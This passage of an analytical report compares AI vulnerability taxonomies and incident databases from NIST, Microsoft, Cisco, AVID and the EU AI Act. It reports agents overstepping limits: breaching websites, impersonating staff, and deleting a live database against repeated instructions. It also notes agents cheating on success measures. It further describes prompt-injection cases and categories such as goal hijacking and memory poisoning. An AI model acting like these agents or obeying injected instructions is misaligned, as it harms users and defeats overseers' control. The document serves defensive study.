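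The owners of the Instagram accounts lost control of them, but whether a machine learning vulnerability was the cause depends on how the bot failed. If people persuaded the model to ignore its instructions, the flaw was in an AI component. If the bot could change any account's details without checking who was asking, the flaw was a missing permission check, which would be just as dangerous behind an ordinary web form.

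The court petition reportedly contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate Galileu, an AI tool. This indirect prompt injection came from someone with an interest in a real lawsuit, which is some evidence that researchers aren't the only people who try such attacks. It was only an attempt, so it fails the third criterion. If it had worked, the other side could have lost the case unfairly, perhaps without ever finding out why.

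In the Claude breach, an outside security firm exploited a vulnerability in third-party software. This exposed companies' personal and organisational data, a clear loss of privacy. Because Claude's model was not involved, this is a traditional flaw in an AI company's service. It belongs in a catalogue of AI incidents but not in a count of harm from machine learning vulnerabilities.

### Attacks that use AI

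In many recent attacks, AI is the attacker's tool and not the target. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public dataset, lists 289 reported cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or credibly appear to have used it. There were 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. The dataset classes the evidence as confirmed for 146 of them, strong for 110 and suspected for 33. In most, AI assisted a human attacker, but in 25 it ran the attack on its own.

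These attacks fail Tuovinen and Halunen's fourth criterion. A criminal who uses a language model to write ransomware exploits a weakness in the victim's database, and the model may be doing what its user wants. Some of these cases may involve misuse enablement, but few reports are likely to include whether the attacker had to bypass a restriction.

Agents can also break into systems when nobody has asked them to. According to the OECD monitor, a rogue OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department's website in June 2026, after which the prime minister announced a new AI safety regulator. In October, according to the AI Incident Database, agents being evaluated by the testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff.

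These cases don't fit the criteria well. The fourth criterion excludes the weakness an agent exploits because it is in someone else's website. But the agent has also gone wrong, and its developer can learn more from the incident than the website's owner can. AVID's term "failure mode" covers this, but a taxonomy that assumes a human attacker and an AI victim does not.

### CORTEX and its 29 groups

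The researchers behind *CORTEX*, the risk score mentioned earlier, reached much higher numbers for attacks on AI. The table gives their counts for the two largest of their 29 vulnerability groups and for five groups of attacks:

| Group | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Toxic or misinformation outputs | 66 |
| Discriminatory outcomes | 57 |
| Prompt injection and manipulation | 42 |
| Training data poisoning | 31 |
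| Adversarial input attacks | 17 |
| Membership inference or inversion | 14 |
| Model extraction or cloning | 12 |

There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. The counts for all 29 groups add up to only 624, about half of the 1,200 or more incidents the researchers say they sorted. The groups also overlap. For example, Amazon's hiring tool could go under "discriminatory outcomes" or "training bias – demographic", which has 29 incidents.

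The counts for attacks also look too high. The five attack groups contain 116 incidents in total, but only 76 of the 988 incidents with MIT labels are under "privacy and security", which also includes accidental leaks. The two projects didn't use exactly the same set of incidents, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. Some of the 116 may be demonstrations that harmed nobody, since the CORTEX researchers didn't require harm or a malicious attacker.

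The problem carries over into the risk score, because the researchers estimate a vulnerability's likelihood from how often it appears in the database. They rate likelihood (*L*) and impact (*I*) from 0 to 5 and combine them as

*U* = 1 − e^(−3*LI*/25)

They multiply *U* by 0.35 and add points for context, such as how much regulation applies and which safeguards are missing. In their example of a general-purpose chatbot, the context adds the same 0.4375 to every group, so the final score is

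*S* = 0.35*U* + 0.4375

Model extraction scores 0.617, or "moderate", based on a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3. The true likelihood could be much higher if companies rarely notice that someone has copied their model. A likelihood of 5 would raise the score to 0.73, or "high". A group with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.438 because of the chatbot's context, which accounts for more than half of even the highest score, 0.770 for discriminatory outcomes.

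The researchers acknowledge that the databases suffer from underreporting and from biases towards certain regions and industries, and that their impact scores rely heavily on expert judgment. They also run simulations that vary the inputs, usually by a few per cent, but these can't correct for incidents missing from the data.

### Categories with many papers and few incidents

Despite their flaws, the sources roughly agree on where research attention and reported harm differ. Adversarial examples, membership inference and model extraction have a large academic literature but few documented victims. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists 93 distinct threats to machine learning systems, of which 55 came from academic papers, 26 from MITRE ATLAS and only 12 from the AI Incident Database. These figures count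 kinds of threat, not how often each occurs, but they suggest that much of the field's knowledge comes from laboratories.

Higher attack counts need checking. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 adversarial attacks, 53.6% of them aimed at the model itself, in a dataset named after ATLAS. But ATLAS had only 42 case studies in its February 2026 version, so it isn't clear where the other attacks came from.

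Toxic output, discrimination and scams, by contrast, are common in incident databases but much less so in the security literature. Piao and colleagues also found this when they compared research papers with incidents. Many of these cases don't need a technical attack. Someone who wants to steal money can clone a voice with an ordinary AI product, which is far easier than poisoning a bank's training data.

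Taxonomies of attacks on AI tend to neglect conventional software flaws too. Foundjem and colleagues also examined 854 machine learning code repositories. The most frequent vulnerabilities were denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold. All three are much older than modern machine learning. The PyTorch and Claude cases suggest that attackers will use such flaws when they can.

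Prompt injection falls in between. It has many papers and a growing number of real cases, including the trading bot, though it ranked low in OWASP's incident data.

A lack of reported incidents is stronger evidence that no harm occurred for some categories than for others. If altered road signs were causing crashes, someone would probably have noticed by now, because investigators examine crashes and journalists follow self-driving cars closely. Most such attacks also failed in tests against real cars, which suggests that they have caused few crashes. Membership inference is harder to notice, because the attacker only sends queries that look like anyone else's. A patient whose neighbour learned her diagnosis from a hospital's model would have no reason to suspect the model, and neither would the hospital.

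## How can a taxonomy keep up as AI systems change?

AI systems change faster than most organisations revise their lists of vulnerabilities. When attackers find a new method that fits an existing category, the maintainers only need to add an example. But developers also build new kinds of systems, such as agents, that sometimes fail in ways no category describes. People also change their minds about what counts as a vulnerability. This disrupts a catalogue the most, because it can make records wrong that were correct when written.

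### NIST's 2023 and 2025 editions

NIST labels the previous edition of its taxonomy "2023", although Vassilev and colleagues published it in January 2024. The current edition followed in March 2025. Both use the same five dimensions and the same three main goals (availability, integrity and privacy), but a good deal changed at the lower levels:

| Subject | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
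| Reference numbers | No index of numbered attacks | An index with numbers such as NISTAML.022 |
| Agents | One item in a list of common practices | A short section of their own |
| Supply chain | Poisoning, and model files that run an attacker's code | Poisoning |
| Fourth goal for generative AI | Abuse violations | Misuse enablement |
| Failures outside its scope | Unintentional ones, including "data or algorithm biases" | Non-adversarial ones, with inaccuracy as the example |

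Some of the new attacks fitted the old categories. For example, Vassilev and colleagues classify Phantom as an integrity attack by indirect prompt injection. In Phantom, an attacker can manipulate a chatbot's answers by placing one poisoned document in a database that the chatbot searches.

Vassilev and colleagues discuss agents in a section of their taxonomy but don't give them a separate category. They reason that agents rely on generative models, so they can suffer many of the same attacks. The damage differs because a hijacked agent can run code or send data to an attacker. Their description of security research on agents as "still in its early stages" was fair in March 2025, but the section now seems sparse compared with the lists that companies have written since.

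In the supply chain section of the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues included flaws in the file formats that developers use to share models. With some formats, just opening a downloaded file can run an attacker's code. The 2025 edition has no section on these flaws and concentrates on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. An analyst who counted supply chain attacks under each edition could therefore find fewer under the second, even though the files are no safer.

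The new name for the fourth goal reflects a new definition. An "abuse violation" meant repurposing a generative system for the attacker's own ends, and the examples included promoting hate speech or discrimination and inciting violence against specific groups. "Misuse enablement" depends only on whether someone gets round the owner's restrictions. Using an unrestricted model to write propaganda against an ethnic minority fits the 2023 definition fairly well but not the 2025 one, because there are no restrictions to get round. The change also removed discrimination from the description of the category. Anyone who labelled incidents "abuse" in 2024 would have to reread them, because just renaming the label could misclassify some.

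In the text, NISTAML.016 is the number for availability attacks by indirect prompt injection and NISTAML.017 is the number for those that use time-consuming tasks, but neither number is in the index.

Vassilev and colleagues planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the two editions came out about 14 months apart, and a third is now overdue. They offer their definitions as a starting point and don't claim that the taxonomy is complete. A yearly edition could cover only some of the research. The researchers note that one online archive received more than 11,354 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024, or roughly nine a day.

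### Microsoft's grid for agents

In April 2025, Microsoft published a taxonomy specifically for AI agents, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues. It classifies each failure mode by whether it concerns security or safety, and by whether it is unique to agents or also occurs in other AI systems but matters more in agents. A security failure is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and typically harms users or society, for instance by giving one group of users worse service.

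| | New with agents | Known from other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 6, including agent impersonation and multi-agent jailbreaks | 10, including memory poisoning, indirect prompt injection and excessive agency |
| Safety | 4, including harms of allocation among several users and an organisation's loss of knowledge | 7, including bias amplification, hallucinations and parasocial relationships (users' one-sided attachments to an AI) |

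This is a change from the 2019 list of failure modes, which had no category for discrimination. Siva Kumar, the first author of that list, also worked on this one. The new split also depends on what goes wrong, not on whether there is an attacker, so "incorrect permissions" can count as a security failure before anyone exploits them. Some cases will fit both halves. If an attacker manipulates a bank's agent into giving one ethnic group worse service, the agent has lost integrity and customers in that group have suffered discrimination.

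Bryan and colleagues leave out failures that agents inherit from the underlying model, unless being an agent adds something to them. They also say the list isn't exhaustive and some failure modes won't apply to some agents. Microsoft called the taxonomy a "first iteration".

### Seven additions after a year of testing

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories:

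- Agentic supply chain compromise: a component from another supplier, such as a plugin, contains text that changes what the agent does.
- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different goal.
- Inter-agent trust escalation: one agent claims a false identity or permissions it doesn't have, and another accepts the claim without checking.
- Computer use agent visual attack: something on the screen carries instructions for an agent that operates a computer as a person would.
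- Session context contamination: material from early in a long session biases the agent's later steps.
- MCP and plugin abuse: an attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools, chiefly the Model Context Protocol (MCP).
- Capability or architecture disclosure: the agent reveals how it works, including the names of its tools.

The 2025 version relied heavily on interviews and threat modelling, but for the revision Microsoft could draw on twelve months of attacking working agents. The agents had changed too. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, came out in January 2026 and spread quickly, and a security audit soon found 512 vulnerabilities in it. In 2025, software related to MCP received 99 CVE numbers. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had also moved from research into products, and the first version had no category for them.

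Not all seven additions would be new categories in other taxonomies. In NIST's, hidden instructions in an image would be a form of indirect prompt injection. Two of the additions overlap, because a plugin whose description contains malicious instructions could count as supply chain compromise or as plugin abuse. Naming a category after MCP is risky, since developers may replace the protocol in a few years.

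The older categories held up well. Microsoft's testers most consistently exploited the bypass of human approval, which was already in the 2025 grid. They also found indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning very often. Microsoft says that testing disproved some of its earlier predictions, but it doesn't name them. Its announcement also doesn't mention removing any categories, and a taxonomy that only grows will eventually be hard to use.

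Capability disclosure can become more serious as AI systems change. Microsoft points out that when an ordinary chatbot reveals its instructions, the damage is mostly to the company's reputation. When an agent does the same, an attacker may learn enough to plan something close to a white-box attack. The model may behave the same way in both cases, but the agent has tools that an attacker could misuse.

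### Security gained and safety did not

All seven new categories look like security failures by Microsoft's definitions, though its announcement doesn't assign them to either half of the grid. Six involve a person or a compromised agent manipulating the system, and the seventh is a loss of confidentiality. If all seven count as security failures, security's share of the taxonomy rose from 16 of 27 categories (59%) to 23 of 34 (68%). None of the new categories concerns bias, consent or people's dependence on agents.

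This is weak evidence that agents' security problems grew faster than their ethical ones. Microsoft's red team looked for failures that a tester can cause on purpose. When an organisation gradually forgets how to do its own accounts, or a user becomes attached to an agent, the harm may take months to appear, and the people affected are not testers. If new categories come mainly from red teaming, the safety half of the list will hardly grow. Microsoft could correct for this by also using complaints, audits and incident reports when it revises the list.

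Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes a different kind of revision, to a taxonomy that was only nine months old. The new version has a top-level category for agents that go wrong without any identifiable outside instruction, including those that exceed their authority, drift from their goal or cheat on the measure of success. In one of Cisco's examples, from July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. No attacker was involved, and people had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. A security company can add such failures to its taxonomy if it looks at incidents as well as attacks.

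However, a well-hidden attack could be misclassified as drift, because a case counts as drift if the analyst can't identify an outside instruction. The rival lender's poisoning could similarly pass for ordinary bias.

Cisco also merged prompt injection and jailbreaks at the top level, because people found them hard to tell apart. It expects that five researchers would disagree about the hardest cases, though it doesn't report testing this. Lower-level entries still record where the input came from, which matters for choosing a defence. This arrangement seems sensible, but the new version reuses the code OB-002, which used to mean "jailbreak" and now means an agent's failure without outside direction. Jailbreaks in a company's old records would be read as failures of that kind if the records didn't note the version.

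### AVID's rebuild

AVID made larger changes in its March 2026 rebuild. It now covers only general-purpose AI, including downloadable generative models, closed services such as ChatGPT, developer tools, and finished applications and agents. Majumdar says the reason is that many serious failures now happen in whole systems, not just in models.

The narrower scope makes the database easier to keep current, and Majumdar promises a release every week or two. But the scope also excludes much of what AI ethics has studied. A new report about a bank's biased loan model would probably fall outside AVID's scope, as would one about Amazon's hiring tool. The bank report would qualify if the same biased result came from a general-purpose chatbot.

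The 277 new reports came from published CVE records, including those for OpenClaw, from automated tests of language models, and from companies and members of the public. Majumdar gives three examples of failures that AVID now records. The first lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, and the second lets someone get round a permission check. Both are old types of software flaw in new AI products. Only the third, in which prompt injection lets an attacker run code, depends on a language model. Importing CVE records is an easy way to fill a database, but it will mostly add reports of security flaws, because accidental bias rarely gets a CVE number.

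AVID has stopped adding new "vulnerabilities" to its database and plans to wait for an agreed definition, which Majumdar wants to work out with other organisations. The pause keeps out entries that a later definition would exclude. But AVID also used vulnerabilities to group reports. Without such an entry, a reader who finds ten similar reports may not know whether they all describe the same flaw.

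### One database, several taxonomies

AVID's Taxonomy Library contains the taxonomies that people can now apply to AVID's reports. They share a standard machine-readable format, and organisations can add their own.

The arrangement makes revision much easier because the evidence stays the same when a taxonomy changes, so people can reclassify the original report. Majumdar argues that no single taxonomy can cover everything that could go wrong with AI, and the repeated revisions elsewhere make that hard to dispute.

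The cost is that people lose a common language. If a security team reports 40 cases of prompt injection and a policy team reports 25 of manipulation, their manager can't tell from the totals whether these are 65 cases or 40. The number of translations between taxonomies also grows quickly. For *n* taxonomies, the number of pairs is

*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

Ten taxonomies form 45 pairs, and whenever one taxonomy changes, someone has to check the nine pairs that include it. A shared database avoids most of this work, because two teams can look up which reports they both counted. Someone still has to label the reports, though, and classifying 277 reports under four taxonomies takes 1,108 decisions.

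On balance, the library is worth the loss for a database, because its users can always go back to the evidence. It would work badly for a company's disclosure policy or a news report, where readers see only the word. Such texts need a few widely understood terms, and "prompt injection" is useful partly because so many people know it. In a database, every label should also include the name and version of its taxonomy, or cases like Cisco's OB-002 will cause confusion.

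### When the law names the attacks

Companies can ignore a voluntary taxonomy, but the European Union has put a short list of attacks into law. The European Commission's *Article 15* page on the EU AI Act explains that high-risk systems must be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that high-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their vulnerabilities, with protection suited to the risks.

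As the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya puts it, the protective measures must address five things "where appropriate":

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, meaning manipulation of pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

The list does not name prompt injection. A court could treat hidden instructions in an email as an input designed to make a model err, but the fit is awkward, because an assistant that forwards a patient's letters in response has correctly carried out an instruction from the wrong person. "Model flaws" is broad enough to cover almost anything, including new problems, but it gives developers very little guidance on what to do.

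The legal and technical meanings of a term can also diverge. In NIST's taxonomy, model poisoning includes harmful updates in federated learning, while the Act describes it as tampering with pre-trained components. A bank's lawyers and engineers could both say they had dealt with model poisoning and mean different things. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) also finds shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect the legal terms with machine learning research.

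The phrase about third parties matters for ethics because it limits which harms this part of Article 15 covers. It clearly covers a rival lender who poisons a bank's data, but not a bank that builds a discriminatory model itself. Whether it covers an ordinary customer who jailbreaks a chatbot is unclear. This part of the article also excludes a loan model that is unfair by accident, though the Act has separate requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality.

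Companies don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. The Act's obligations for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, as a text from the Council of the EU explains. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time.

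The Act came into force in August 2024, so its list of attacks will be more than three years old by the time most companies have to comply. Microsoft's taxonomy for agents didn't exist when legislators wrote that list, and Microsoft has already revised the taxonomy once.

An advantage of fixing categories in law is that they are harder to drop. AVID could remove loan models from its scope with an announcement on its website, but a bank can't ignore data poisoning, which Article 15 names, just because the defences are expensive. The law could reasonably name broad types of attack and leave the details to technical standards, which are easier to revise, though this only works if the standards are published.

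### Can any list be complete?

Tuovinen and Halunen point out that almost any failure might be exploitable in some setting. This implies that no list of AI vulnerabilities can be complete, because people keep finding new uses for general-purpose AI, which will make more failures exploitable.

Suppose a language model sometimes confuses 3 April with 4 March because people write dates in different orders. This is a minor error in a chatbot that answers history questions. But if a company uses the same model in an agent that pays invoices, a supplier who notices the error can write due dates in a way that gets invoices paid a month early. The error has become a vulnerability even though the model hasn't changed, and it would have been strange for a taxonomy to list it as one before the model was used for payments.

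The argument is sound for lists of particular failures, but a taxonomy can also be complete by having a place for every failure without naming each one in advance. The invoice trick is an integrity violation under NIST's definition, because the supplier deliberately makes the system misperform for its own benefit. An analyst could have classified the trick on the day somebody discovered it.

The revision histories partly support this reply. NIST kept availability, integrity and privacy from one edition to the next, and Microsoft still defines security failures by the traditional three properties. But other broad categories changed. NIST redefined its fourth goal after 14 months, and Cisco changed its top level after nine. The categories that lasted describe what someone loses, while Cisco's merged categories describe how an attacker manipulates a model. Methods of attack change quickly, but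 people will presumably still want their data to be secret and their systems to work. Upper categories are therefore likely to last longer if they describe losses. Methods can go at the lower levels, where changing them causes less trouble.

Stability has two drawbacks. Very broad categories provide little detail, so knowing that an attack damaged integrity doesn't help an engineer repair the system. A stable set of categories also preserves its omissions. The traditional three properties have never included fairness, and adding more kinds of attack beneath them still leaves no category for a loan model that is unfair by accident.

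Every six months or so, maintainers could also test whether the taxonomy needs revision by asking several analysts to classify a sample of recent incidents and attacks under the existing rules. If many cases fit nowhere, the taxonomy probably needs a new category. If the cases fit but agreement between the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, has fallen since the previous test, the definitions have become unclear, and it may be better to merge two categories, as Cisco did, than to add another. The sample should include complaints from people whom AI systems have treated badly, because attacks alone would not reveal that the taxonomy lacked a category for unfairness.
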